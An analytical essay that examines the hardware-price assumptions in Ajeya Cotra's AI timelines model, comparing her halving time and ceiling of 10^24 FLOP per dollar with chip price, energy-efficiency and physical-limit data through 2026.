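Cotra gave three considerations for a halving time of 2.5 years, which *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) quotes in full. First, prices had halved only every three to four years between about 2008 and 2018. She thought this recent period was more informative than older data, other things being equal, and fairly likely to reflect diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. Second, the earlier, faster trend had lasted much longer and had continued through more than one change of hardware, so she did not want to project one slow decade over a period several times as long. Third, a technical adviser had told her that Nvidia's new A100 was substantially more powerful than the V100, which might fit a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years better than one of 3.5.

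She chose a doubling time of 2.5 years as a compromise. It is midway between 1.5 years, the middle of her one-to-two-year range for Moore's law, and 3.5 years, the middle of the recent range.

Comparing two chips provides only weak evidence. The V100 came out in 2017, three years before the A100. Over that period, a halving time of 2.5 years implies a 2.3-fold gain, and a halving time of 3.5 years implies a 1.8-fold gain. Uncertainty about what buyers actually paid could easily hide that difference. Cotra later estimated that the A100 was two to three times as good per dollar as the V100, which fits any halving time from 1.9 to 3 years.

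The argument from the longer trend is better, but the history of the industry weakens it too. Progress recovered after the slow decade from 1975 to 1985, but the industry can hardly repeat the gains behind that recovery. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* also finds this argument weak, and expects prices to keep halving every three to four years, or more slowly. It gives only a 20% chance to a sustained speed-up over the next twenty years that then holds for another thirty.

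This disagreement matters much more for forecasts of 2050 than for forecasts of 2100. If prices halved every 3.5 years from 2025 on, FLOP per dollar would rise 140-fold by 2050, compared with a thousandfold in Cotra's model. It would reach 10^24 in 2099, however, and the two forecasts would be nearly equal in 2100. The slow trend in AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing*, a tenfold fall in price every 10 to 16 years, would make computing 4.7 to 7.5 orders of magnitude cheaper over 75 years, a range that includes Cotra's 6.4.

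Computing could therefore become six orders of magnitude cheaper by 2100 without a return to faster progress, provided the slow pace of the 2010s lasts for another three-quarters of a century. At any slower pace, the industry would not reach Cotra's ceiling before 2100, so the ceiling would hardly affect a forecast for this century.

### The 144-fold estimate

Cotra's bottom-up estimate appears in an appendix on how much silicon chips could still improve in the medium term. The estimate covers about twenty years and is the product of five factors, which *Transformative AI and Compute* lists.

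| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 |
| Chip designs suited to deep learning | 6 |
| Development costs spread over longer product cycles | 2 |
| Purchase price spread over a longer working life | 2 |
| Economies of scale, specialisation and closer optimisation | 2 |
| All five together | 144 |

The first factor is the remaining gain from Moore's law. If the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling every two years, it would grow a thousandfold in twenty years. Cotra allowed only a threefold gain from transistors over that time, so she had already accounted for critics' objection that Moore's law is ending.

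The sixfold gain from chip design comes from shorter number formats and better connections between chips. Faster connections raise utilisation rather than peak speed, so part of this gain would not appear in a dataset of peak speeds.

Bitcoin mining shows how far specialisation can go. Miners repeat one fixed calculation, and chips that can do nothing else are orders of magnitude more efficient at it than general-purpose processors. The market for AI is also large enough to pay for dedicated chips, but AI developers keep changing their methods. If the field settled on one design, six orders of magnitude could prove far too low. Even then, specialisation would be a one-time gain. Similarly, a commenter on *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* expects the price of computation for AI training to fall faster than the price of computation in general for perhaps ten years, but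 not permanently.

The remaining three factors make chips cheaper without making them better. A chipmaker that releases a new generation every two years or so has to recover each generation's development cost in that time. If progress slows and a generation stays on sale twice as long, the maker can spread that cost over more chips, and competition should then push the price down. But this can halve the price only if development costs and the profit that competition can remove make up at least half of it to begin with, because longer product cycles don't reduce the cost of fabricating and packaging each chip.

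Similarly, if the next generation of chips is only slightly better, buyers can keep their current ones for six years instead of three, which halves the hardware cost of each operation. The last factor combines several smaller savings from a mature industry that produces in bulk and keeps refining a stable design. These would reduce the cost of the chips relative to the cost of their electricity.

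The two groups of factors are compatible only if chips improve slowly enough. Better chips account for a 3 × 6 = 18-fold gain over twenty years, or a doubling every 4.8 years. At that pace a three-year-old chip is still worth running, so longer product cycles and longer working lives are plausible. If chips improved much faster, owners would keep replacing them early and most of the eightfold saving would disappear. *Transformative AI and Compute* describes hardware as first getting better and then getting cheaper. A slowdown in chip technology would therefore slow the fall in the price of computation less than the technical figures suggest.

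Over twenty years, a doubling every 2.5 years gives eight doublings, or a 256-fold gain. The bottom-up estimate reaches 56% of that, equivalent to a doubling every 2.8 years. This is a gain of 2.2 orders of magnitude, close to the curve's 2.4, so Cotra's separate reasoning about chips roughly supports the first two decades of her curve.

The agreement is looser than it seems, because each factor is a round guess. Dividing all five by 1.5 would reduce the gain to 19-fold, and multiplying them all by 1.5 would raise it to about 1,100-fold. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel, but the savings from longer product cycles and from longer working lives both depend on how much progress slows, so those two guesses could be wrong in the same direction.

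Multiplying the factors also treats hardware as the whole cost of computation. The last three lower the cost of hardware and leave the electricity bill alone. Suppose that electricity makes up a tenth of the cost at the outset and that better chips cut the energy per operation 18-fold, in step with the hardware cost. The cost of an operation then falls to

0.9 ÷ 144 + 0.1 ÷ 18 = 0.0118

of its original level, which is an 85-fold gain. If electricity starts at a quarter of the cost, as it did for the supercomputer Titan, the gain is only 52-fold. Cotra did foresee that electricity might become the main cost of computation once chips were cheap enough. Energy use would then largely determine how much further prices could fall.

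### The remaining four orders of magnitude

If the 144-fold gain is accepted, reaching the model's ceiling would still require a further 17,000-fold gain, which is 4.2 of the 6.4 orders of magnitude forecast after 2025. Measured from 2020, the remaining gap is about 70,000-fold, or 4.8 of seven orders. Either way, about two-thirds of the forecast goes beyond what Cotra estimated in detail.

According to *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, a 2023 post that compares her reasons with those of other forecasters, her main argument for such low prices is that new technologies will arrive. One example is optical computing, which uses light instead of electric currents. *Transformative AI and Compute* illustrates the same idea with the history of the industry, which moved from mechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and finally integrated circuits,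 the chips of today. Engineers are always exploring alternatives, and the industry moves to one when it becomes cheaper than the current technology.

The historical argument is weaker than the list of technologies suggests. Integrated circuits have dominated for more than fifty years, and most of the roughly eleven orders of magnitude gained since the 1960s came from improving them. The earlier replacements happened in the first decades of electronic computing, when machines were few and factories were cheap. Past replacements are a reason to expect another one eventually, but they do not show when it will come or how much cheaper it would make computation.

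On Cotra's curve, however, a doubling takes 2.5 years, so the 144-fold gain is used up by about 2043. The 17,000-fold gain then takes another 14 doublings, or 35 years, to about 2078. To keep to the curve, a new technology would have to match silicon on price by the early 2040s, when manufacturers will have been refining silicon chips for some eighty years, and then improve as fast as silicon had. Otherwise, silicon itself would have to improve by more than Cotra's five factors allow.

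The other forecasters in the comparison took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Some of them also mentioned new technologies but gave the argument less weight. They pointed to physical limits, the growing difficulty of progress, shortages of rare materials, the chance of a global catastrophe, and a shift of design effort from arithmetic to memory. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* finds that Cotra mentions some of these but leaves out rare materials and memory. Leaving out memory is the more serious omission, because data movement already limits how much of a chip's peak speed users get.

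### Why half?

Nothing in physics or economics implies that one half is the right fraction, though the rule makes some sense as a judgement that progress will continue but get harder. The model's 6.4 orders of magnitude over the 75 years to 2100 average 0.085 a year. The earlier eleven orders over sixty years averaged 0.18 a year, so the forecast is for progress at a little under half its past speed.

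The result also depends on the starting year. AI Impacts' figure for the gain from 1940 to 2014 is twice the gain since 1985. The table applies the rule to several of the historical estimates.

| Basis for the past gain | Past gain (orders of magnitude) | Half of it | Resulting ceiling (FLOP per dollar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muehlhauser and Rieber's data, 1940–2014 | 14.2 | 7.1 | 1 × 10^24 |
| Stretch to the V100, 1961–2020 | 12.2 | 6.1 | 1 × 10^23 |
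| Nordhaus's and Coyle and Hampton's rates, 1960–2020 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 2 × 10^22 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom's FLOP/s trend over sixty years | 7.8 | 3.9 | 8 × 10^20 |
| Nordhaus's and Coyle and Hampton's rates, 1985–2020 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 3 × 10^20 |

*Each ceiling is measured from 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2020.*

The highest of these ceilings is about 4,000 times the lowest. Cotra's own 10^24 happens to match the gain since 1940 better than the gain since the 1960s. Integrated circuits came into use in the 1960s, so her starting date might be a reasonable basis for estimating a ceiling for silicon. But Cotra expected much of the future gain to come from something else.

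The size of the past gain also depends on the unit. Epoch AI cites a long-run doubling time of 2.32 years for FLOP/s per dollar, which gives 7.8 orders of magnitude in sixty years, the same as Sandberg and Bostrom's trend. By that measure, six more orders would be three-quarters of the past gain rather than half, and an initial doubling time of 2.5 years would be only slightly slower than the past rate.

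A forecaster who had used the rule in 1980 would have done badly. By Nordhaus's rates, computing had become three orders of magnitude cheaper since 1960, so the rule would have allowed another 1.5. The actual gain by 2020 was 7.5, even without counting the switch to GPUs. In 2000 the rule would have allowed four more orders. Over the next twenty years, the cost of computing fell by about 2.5 orders on CPUs and perhaps 3.5 for buyers who moved to GPUs, so the gains had not exceeded that forecast by 2020, though for GPU users they were close.

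It is also odd that, under the rule, a larger past gain implies a larger future one. If physics sets a fixed limit, every order of magnitude already gained leaves one fewer to gain. The past gain is therefore poor evidence of how much cheaper computing can still become, even though it is good evidence of how inventive the industry is.

Someone who knew nothing about the limit would have reason to expect the remaining gain to be more than half the past gain. Suppose that 2020 is equally likely to fall at any point in the whole course of progress, counted in orders of magnitude. There is then a two-in-three chance that it falls within the first two-thirds, which would leave at least half as many orders of magnitude as the industry has already gained. There is an even chance that at least as many remain. By that reasoning, Cotra's ceiling is cautious. But several sources of the past gain have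 largely run out, which suggests that 2020 falls later in the course than this reasoning assumes.

A better argument for roughly six orders is based on the causes of past progress. About seven of the eleven or twelve orders came from faster clocks, cheaper machines and GPUs, and the other four or five came from doing more work in each cycle. If gains of that second kind continued at their sixty-year pace, they would add between five and seven orders from 2020 to 2100. Cotra's 18-fold gain from better chips in twenty years is slightly slower, at five orders over eighty years. This argument gives a figure close to hers without relying on the factor of one half. It still assumes that chips can keep improving at that pace until 2100, which depends on physics and money.

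### Cotra's confidence in the forecast

Cotra put little weight on these numbers. She had spent most of her effort estimating the computation a transformative system would require, so she called her hardware estimates "unusually unstable" and expected that a conversation with a hardware expert could easily change her mind. She thought many readers would know more about hardware prices than she did, and urged them to put their own figures into the model.

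The model does not reflect this doubt. Cotra said in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, the host of an AI safety podcast, that her estimate of the computation required spans about 22 orders of magnitude, but the model uses a single curve for the price of computation, with one halving time and one ceiling. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* makes this its main objection, because the final probabilities leave out uncertainty about prices. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, quoted in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, also criticised the single fixed halving time. Cotra did test more conservative and more aggressive assumptions, but the central forecast does not show the resulting range.

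Modest uncertainty about the halving time produces a wide range of prices. If the halving time is between two and four years, FLOP per dollar in 2050 could be anywhere from 3 × 10^19 to 2.3 × 10^21, a 76-fold spread, and the ceiling would affect neither end. The industry would reach the ceiling in the late 2060s with a halving time of two years, but not until 2110 with four, even with uninterrupted exponential growth.

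The tournament offers a rough outside check on the halving time. Hadshar inferred one from the computing prices that superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, expected for 2024 and 2050. The median was 4.1 years. If that held throughout, prices would fall by 5.5 orders of magnitude between 2025 and 2100. Some of these forecasters' short-term predictions about AI soon proved badly wrong, so *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* gives their view little weight and prefers their shortest halving time, which is close to Cotra's 2.5 years.

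The tournament's questions about prices stopped at 2050, so its forecasters did not estimate the ceiling. In the interview with Filan, Cotra said she would be "very excited" for somebody to work out where, when, and why hardware progress will end.

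## Has the price of computation followed the forecast since 2020?

The price of computation has fallen about as fast as Cotra forecast. She expected it to halve every 2.5 years, which implies a fourfold gain in computation per dollar between late 2020 and the end of 2025. The actual gain for AI chips was 3.4 to 4.2 times, depending on how one counts. But a dollar buys about seven times as much computation as she forecast for 2025, because she based her starting price on an old chip rented at a high rate.

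### The chips sold since 2023

For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI divides the total performance of the AI chips sold, across 24 models, by what buyers spent on them in constant 2025 dollars. This gives more weight to chips that sell in larger numbers. Epoch AI measures performance in bit-operations per second, multiplying each chip's speed by the number of bits.

The average rose from 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second per dollar in early 2023 to 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025. A line fitted through the twelve quarters gives a growth rate of 49% a year, or a doubling time of 1.7 years (90% interval 1.4 to 2.3).

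The fitted line makes growth look faster than it was because growth was so uneven. From the first quarter to the last, average price-performance rose 2.5-fold, or 40% a year, doubling every 2.1 years. Until mid-2024, while most spending went on Nvidia's H100 and H200, it grew by only 6% a year. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, which took almost 80% of spending by the end of 2025. By then the jump was nearly over, and the average rose by only about 2% between the last two quarters. Three years is too short to smooth out jumps of this size.

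Comparing two chips released nine years apart gives a similar rate. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, but has roughly 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose about 37-fold, doubling every 1.7 years.

Spending on AI training gives a rough check on the forecast. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page of headline figures updated in November 2026, reports that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. If both rates apply to the same models, the computation a dollar buys has grown about 1.4-fold a year, doubling every 1.9 years.

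Epoch AI values Google's and Amazon's chips at close to cost, which affects comparisons between chips more than the trend. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300, partly because Nvidia's price includes a large profit, which competition could one day reduce. But the TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 together accounted for only 5% of spending that quarter, and leaving them out lowers average performance per dollar by about 6%.

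But Google's share may be growing. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Google's partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal in computing power to 2 million H100s and twice the previous quarter's computing power. All the chips in Epoch AI's series for the last quarter of 2025 together had the power of about 5.4 million H100s. If cheaply made TPUs take a larger share of spending, the average will rise even if no individual chip improves.

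### Nvidia's data-centre chips since 2007

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period but only one company. It lists the peak speeds, memory, power use and launch prices of 102 chips that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025. The table shows the trends for the whole set.

| | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
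|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62% | 1.4 |
| 32-bit speed | 51% | 1.7 |
| 64-bit speed | 20–40% | 2.1–3.8 |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.4 |
| Launch price | 15% | 5.0 |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | 41% | 2.0 |
| 32-bit speed per dollar | 31% | 2.5 |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 8% | 9.2 |

Chips got faster but also more expensive, so performance per dollar grew more slowly than performance. Prices rose fastest at the top of the range, where the launch price of each year's best chips grew by 23% a year. Performance per dollar grew slightly more slowly for those chips than for Nvidia's range as a whole. Performance per watt grew faster than performance per dollar.

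The prices are not adjusted for inflation. With inflation at about 2.5% a year, the real gains per dollar are roughly 44% a year at 16 bits and 35% at 32 bits. The prices are the weakest part of the data. Nvidia seldom announces an official price for its most powerful chips, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues left about a third of the chips out of the per-dollar analysis because they could not find a reliable price.

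Epoch AI's earlier studies found that computation per dollar grew more slowly at 16 bits, by 30% a year instead of 41%, but at almost the same rate at 32 bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues give two reasons for the differences. Epoch AI included 170 devices from many makers, including devices that few AI developers ever used. It also analysed Tensor Cores, Nvidia's circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, separately from the ordinary arithmetic circuits. Del Sozzo and colleagues combine the two because they share the same limited space on the chip.

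Combining them is sensible, but it includes a one-time gain in the trend. Nvidia introduced 16-bit circuits in 2016 and Tensor Cores in 2017, which together raised 16-bit speed about tenfold. At 41% a year, speed per dollar rises about 470-fold in 18 years. Without the tenfold gain, it would rise 47-fold, doubling every 3.2 years. So the two-year doubling time can continue only if designers keep finding gains that large.

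### Shorter number formats

Shorter number formats have been one of the easiest ways to get more operations per dollar, because halving the length of each number usually doubles a chip's speed. They are also much less precise. A 16-bit format can represent 65,536 values, an 8-bit format 256, and a 4-bit format only 16. In the latest 4-bit formats, groups of numbers share a scaling factor, which restores some of the lost range.

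In 2024 Nvidia presented a thousandfold gain in chip speed over eight years, from 19 × 10^12 operations per second on the P100 to 20,000 × 10^12 on the B200. The P100 figure is for 16-bit numbers and the B200 figure for 4-bit ones, which accounts for a factor of four. Another factor of two comes from "sparsity", a technique for skipping multiplications by zero that works only when at least two of every four numbers are zero. Without these two factors, the gain is about 130-fold, and buyers paid higher prices for part of it.

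As Del Sozzo and colleagues point out, formats cannot keep getting shorter. One bit is the minimum, so going from 16 bits to 1 would give four doublings, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* thinks 8 bits is now probably the usual format for training the largest models. If so, a factor of eight remains at most, or 0.9 orders of magnitude, and the gain would be smaller if developers needed more operations to make up for coarser numbers.

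Cotra expected part of this gain. In passages that Hadshar quotes, she allowed a factor of two for moving from 16 to 8 bits and a factor of three for cheaper communication within and between chips. Together these make up the sixfold gain that she expected from specialised chips within five to ten years, which is part of her 144-fold estimate. If training has moved to 8 bits, the industry has already used up that factor of two.

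The datasets treat formats differently. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* counts only 32-bit operations. This keeps the unit constant over time but leaves out the faster formats that AI developers now use, so it understates how much computation they get for their money. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate a separate trend for each format. But Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so the researchers use 32-bit speeds for older chips, and their 16-bit trend therefore includes one switch to a shorter format. Epoch AI multiplies speed by bits, which is meant to cancel the effect of such switches altogether.

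This correction works less well for the newest chips. The B300, the processor in the GB300, performs about 14,000 × 10^12 operations per second at 4 bits and 4,500 × 10^12 at 8 bits. Multiplying these speeds by the number of bits gives 56,000 × 10^12 at 4 bits, which is 184 times the P100's figure, and 36,000 × 10^12 at 8 bits, which is 118 times. Epoch AI's "roughly 200 times" fits only the 4-bit result, so Epoch AI evidently used the GB300's 4-bit speed.

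A developer who trains at 8 or 16 bits gets about a third less from the GB300 than Epoch AI's measure implies. For that developer, the GB300 is slightly worse value than its predecessor, the GB200. Since the GB300 accounted for more than half of spending at the end of 2025, counting it at 16 bits lowers the average for that quarter by about a fifth. The doubling time since early 2023 then rises from 2.1 years to 2.6.

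Nvidia's chips of 2026 rely on 4-bit arithmetic even more. Nvidia announced that its Vera Rubin generation was in full production, and gives its speed as 50,000 × 10^12 operations per second at 4 bits, 3.6 times the B300's. If Rubin costs twice as much as the B300, it provides 1.8 times as many 4-bit operations per dollar. Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026), in *AI Value Capture*, describe Rubin as a "step jump" in performance relative to the total cost of owning and running it.

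### Memory bandwidth

A chip can calculate only as fast as its memory supplies numbers. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* gives the H100's memory bandwidth, the rate at which its memory can deliver data, as 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second. The chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second, or 300 for every byte. A program that does only 100 operations with each byte leaves the arithmetic circuits idle two-thirds of the time. Memory bandwidth limits training less than everyday use, because training processes many examples at once and so reuses each number it loads. When a chatbot writes an answer, the chip has to load the whole model again for every word or part of a word, so most of its arithmetic capacity goes unused unless it serves many users together.

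In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, memory bandwidth doubled every 3.4 years, while 16-bit speed doubled every 1.4 years. The gap is wider per dollar because the faster memory in recent chips is expensive. Bandwidth per dollar doubled only every nine years. At that rate, it would take more than 180 years for a task whose cost depended only on bandwidth to become a million times cheaper.

Cotra expected the same trend to save money. She estimated that communication made up 70% to 80% of the cost of a GPU, and thought designers could cut the total cost by a factor of about three if they provided more arithmetic for each unit of communication. Designers have done so, and the ratio of 16-bit speed to bandwidth has doubled every 2.5 years. This saves money only if developers can arrange their programs to do more work with each number they load. For programs where they can't, peak FLOP per dollar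 overstates progress.

In the most recent chips, memory bandwidth has kept up with arithmetic speed better than the long trend suggests. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but 43% more bandwidth, which measures of peak speed don't capture. The B200 has 2.4 times the H100's bandwidth and about 2.25 times its 8-bit speed. Epoch AI has built an index that counts memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. By this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold. These figures measure total capacity rather than price, but they suggest that peak speed has recently understated what new chips can do when they run AI models.

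### The forecast for 2025

Cotra's forecast is in FLOP per dollar, so Epoch AI's figure for the end of 2025 needs converting. With 16-bit numbers, a working life of three years and a utilisation of one third, the calculation is:

1.4 × 10^12 ÷ 16 = 8.75 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar

8.75 × 10^10 × 9.5 × 10^7 seconds × 1/3 = 2.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar

Counting the GB300 at its 16-bit speed lowers the result by about a fifth, but converting to the 2020 dollars that Cotra used raises it by about a quarter. The figure therefore remains about 2.8 × 10^18, seven times the 4 × 10^17 that she forecast in 2020.

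Most of the difference comes from the starting point. The next table goes from the rented V100 used in the original forecast to the average chip of late 2025, one change at a time.

| Chip and basis of cost | FLOP per dollar | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| V100, rented at $1 an hour | 1.2 × 10^17 | |
| V100, bought for $10,000 | 3.2 × 10^17 | 2.6-fold |
| A100, bought in late 2020 | 8 × 10^17 | 2.6-fold |
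| Average AI chip bought at the end of 2025 | 2.8 × 10^18 | 3.4-fold |

*16-bit operations, 2020 dollars, three years of use at one third of peak speed.*

Only the third change reflects progress since 2020. The first is purely a change in accounting, since a chip's purchase price leaves out much of what the rent covers, and the second replaces an old chip with one that was already on sale in 2020.

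The table's figure for the A100 is based on Epoch AI's data, in which its performance per dollar in early 2023 was 0.63 times that of an H100 at its 2025 price. Correcting for inflation back to late 2020 reduces this to about 0.55. On the same scale, the average for the end of 2025 is 2.3 by Epoch AI's own measure, a 4.2-fold gain in five years, or 1.9 with the GB300 at 16 bits, a 3.4-fold gain. These gains imply doubling times of 2.4 and 2.8 years, compared with Cotra's 2.5.

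Cotra's 2022 revision, to 3.8 × 10^18, corrected the starting point but did not change the halving time. Two of the three reasons for the revision, the newer A100 and large companies' rental discounts, already applied in 2020, but the original estimate had missed them. The third was a real improvement in utilisation, which had reached one half and so can only double once more.

The chips sold at the end of 2025 give 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar at 50% utilisation, about a tenth more than the revised forecast. This match somewhat overstates the forecast's accuracy, because the revised estimate includes almost nothing for servers, buildings and electricity. Her discount brings the V100's rent down to about 40 cents an hour, barely more than the 38 cents that the chip alone costs. If servers, buildings and electricity cost as much as the chips, a dollar in late 2025 bought about 2 × 10^18 FLOP,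 which is half of the revised forecast but still five times the original one.

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also started too low. Their median forecast for 2024 works out to 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which is less than an A100 already offered when they made the forecast. Hadshar quotes a participant who blamed an outdated Wikipedia article and thought that five of the eight forecasters on one team had used faulty data.

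The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen much faster than the price of computation. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics fell five- to tenfold a year. The price of computation falls only about 1.5-fold a year, so most of the drop must have other causes, mainly better models and software.

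### The pace needed to reach the ceiling

The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP per dollar is 5.6 orders of magnitude, or a little over 18 doublings, above the current 2.8 × 10^18. Reaching it in the 75 years to 2100 requires one doubling every four years, or growth of 19% a year.

| Doubling time (years) | Basis | Year in which FLOP per dollar reaches 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | Epoch AI's fitted trend, 2023–2025 | 2057 |
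| 2.5 | Cotra's forecast | 2072 |
| 2.8 | 16-bit gain since the A100 | 2077 |
| 4.1 | Superforecasters' median | 2101 |

*Assuming steady growth from the end of 2025.*

Prices could therefore fall much more slowly than they have since 2020 and still reach Cotra's ceiling by the end of the century. Doubling the computation a dollar buys every four years would be enough, which is about the pace of the industry's poor decade from 2008 to 2018. But the industry would have to sustain that pace for three-quarters of a century, after it has used up the gains from shorter number formats.

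Recent prices count against the more pessimistic short-term forecasts. If prices had kept halving every 3.5 years, as they did in the 2010s, they would have fallen by a factor of 2.7 between late 2020 and late 2025. Measured prices fell by a factor of 3.4 to 4.2. This is reasonable evidence that the decline has sped up again. The evidence would be stronger if buyers' actual prices were public, because a 25% error in the price of one dominant chip would remove much of the difference.

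The same data provide almost no evidence about the ceiling. On Cotra's logistic curve, a ceiling of 10^24 would have slowed growth by about three parts in a million. Even a ceiling of 10^20, only 36 times the present level, would have slowed growth by 3%, lengthening the doubling time from 2.5 years to 2.6. That change is too small to detect when Epoch AI's interval for the doubling time runs from 1.4 to 2.3 years. If the growth rate is instead proportional to the number of orders of magnitude left before the ceiling, five years at Cotra's pace would have reduced it by about a tenth, also too little to detect.

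## How much room do the physics of silicon chips leave?

Conventional silicon can probably supply about five of the six orders of magnitude, counting from 2020 and assuming 16-bit arithmetic. Cotra's spreadsheet allows seven, which silicon is very unlikely to reach. Even if chips became almost free, a silicon chip would still need a minimum amount of electricity for each operation, which limits how cheap computing can get.

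### The electricity bill

Electricity is still a small part of the cost of computation. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, calculated that an H100 bought for $30,000 uses about $3,000 of electricity in five years. (CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all chips today.) They assumed a price of ten cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly what US industrial customers paid in 2023.

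Now suppose that chips cost nothing and electricity costs five cents per kilowatt-hour. A dollar then buys 20 kilowatt-hours, or 7.2 × 10^7 joules, and the ceiling in Cotra's model requires

10^24 FLOP ÷ (7.2 × 10^7 joules) = 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP per joule

That leaves 72 attojoules for each operation (an attojoule, or aJ, is 10^-18 joules).

Nvidia's Rubin GPU performs 4 × 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits. Nvidia assumes in its performance comparisons that the chip draws 1,800 watts, which gives 2.2 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. A whole data centre is less efficient because it also powers networks, other processors and cooling. Nvidia describes a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which would perform 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. Chips would have to become 6,000 to 9,000 times as efficient to reach the ceiling at this electricity price.

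| Electricity price per kilowatt-hour | Joules per dollar | FLOP per joule needed for 10^24 FLOP per dollar | Multiple of Rubin's efficiency at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 3.6 × 10^7 | 2.8 × 10^16 | 12,500 |
| $0.05 | 7.2 × 10^7 | 1.4 × 10^16 | 6,300 |
| $0.02 | 1.8 × 10^8 | 5.6 × 10^15 | 2,500 |
| $0.01 | 3.6 × 10^8 | 2.8 × 10^15 | 1,300 |

Cheaper electricity lowers the required efficiency only in proportion to its price. Even at one cent per kilowatt-hour, chips would need to become more than a thousand times as efficient. If the ceiling were 10^23 FLOP per dollar, exactly six orders of magnitude above the 2020 level, chips would need a tenth of the efficiency shown in each row.

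If chips were free but no more energy-efficient than today's, computation would become only 1.1 to 1.6 orders of magnitude cheaper. With electricity at five cents per kilowatt-hour, the Rubin site would perform about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP per dollar of electricity if it always ran at peak speed, about 40 times what a dollar bought at the end of 2025. If the chips drew full power while reaching only a third of their peak speed, the factor would be 14.

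### Energy efficiency so far

The energy efficiency of computing has risen quickly for decades. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the energy of one useful operation at about 100 joules in the 1940s and about a picojoule (10^-12 joules) in recent AI chips, a fall of more than twelve orders of magnitude. The pace slowed after Dennard scaling ended. Ho and colleagues cite a figure for 32-bit operations on GPUs, whose efficiency doubled every 2.7 years over the fifteen years to 2023.

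The energy efficiency of AI chips has improved faster at 16 bits. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of the leading chips doubled about every two years. Del Sozzo and colleagues found a doubling every 1.6 years for Nvidia's best data-centre GPU of each year from 2007 to 2025. Like the price-performance trend, this one includes the one-time tenfold gain from 16-bit circuits and Tensor Cores, without which the doubling time would have been about 2.2 years.

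Much of the efficiency gain in Nvidia's latest chips comes from shorter number formats. The next table shows each chip's speed without the sparsity technique, divided by its maximum power.

| Chip | Power (watts) | FLOP per joule at 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 700 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 2.9 × 10^12 | not supported |
| Blackwell Ultra (2025) | 1,400 | 1.8 × 10^12 | 3.6 × 10^12 | 1.1 × 10^13 |
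| Rubin (2026) | 1,800 | 2.2 × 10^12 | 9.7 × 10^12 | 1.9 × 10^13 |

*Calculated from Nvidia's specifications; Rubin's are preliminary.*

Between the H100 and Rubin, 16-bit efficiency rose only 1.6-fold in four years, a doubling every six years. Rubin is four times as fast as the H100 at 16 bits mainly because it draws 2.6 times the power. At 8 bits, efficiency rose 3.4-fold, a doubling every 2.3 years. Nvidia has evidently designed its newest chips for short formats, so the 16-bit figures understate what its engineers could have achieved. But the slowdown at 16 bits does not come only from comparing two Nvidia chips, because Meta's MTIA, which Meta designed for its own use, had already reached 2.1 × 10^12 FLOP per joule at 16 bits by 2024, according to Epoch AI.

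### The Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information must release heat. A memory cell can hold a 0 or a 1, and resetting it to 0 leaves no trace in the cell of which value it held. But the laws of physics that govern individual particles never merge two states into one, so the difference between the two must survive outside the cell. It ends up in the random motion of the surrounding atoms, which is heat.

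Thermodynamics sets a minimum on the heat released by erasing a bit. Erasing a bit that was equally likely to be 0 or 1 reduces the cell's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much entropy, which requires at least kT ln 2 of heat at an absolute temperature T. At room temperature (300 kelvin), this minimum is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit.

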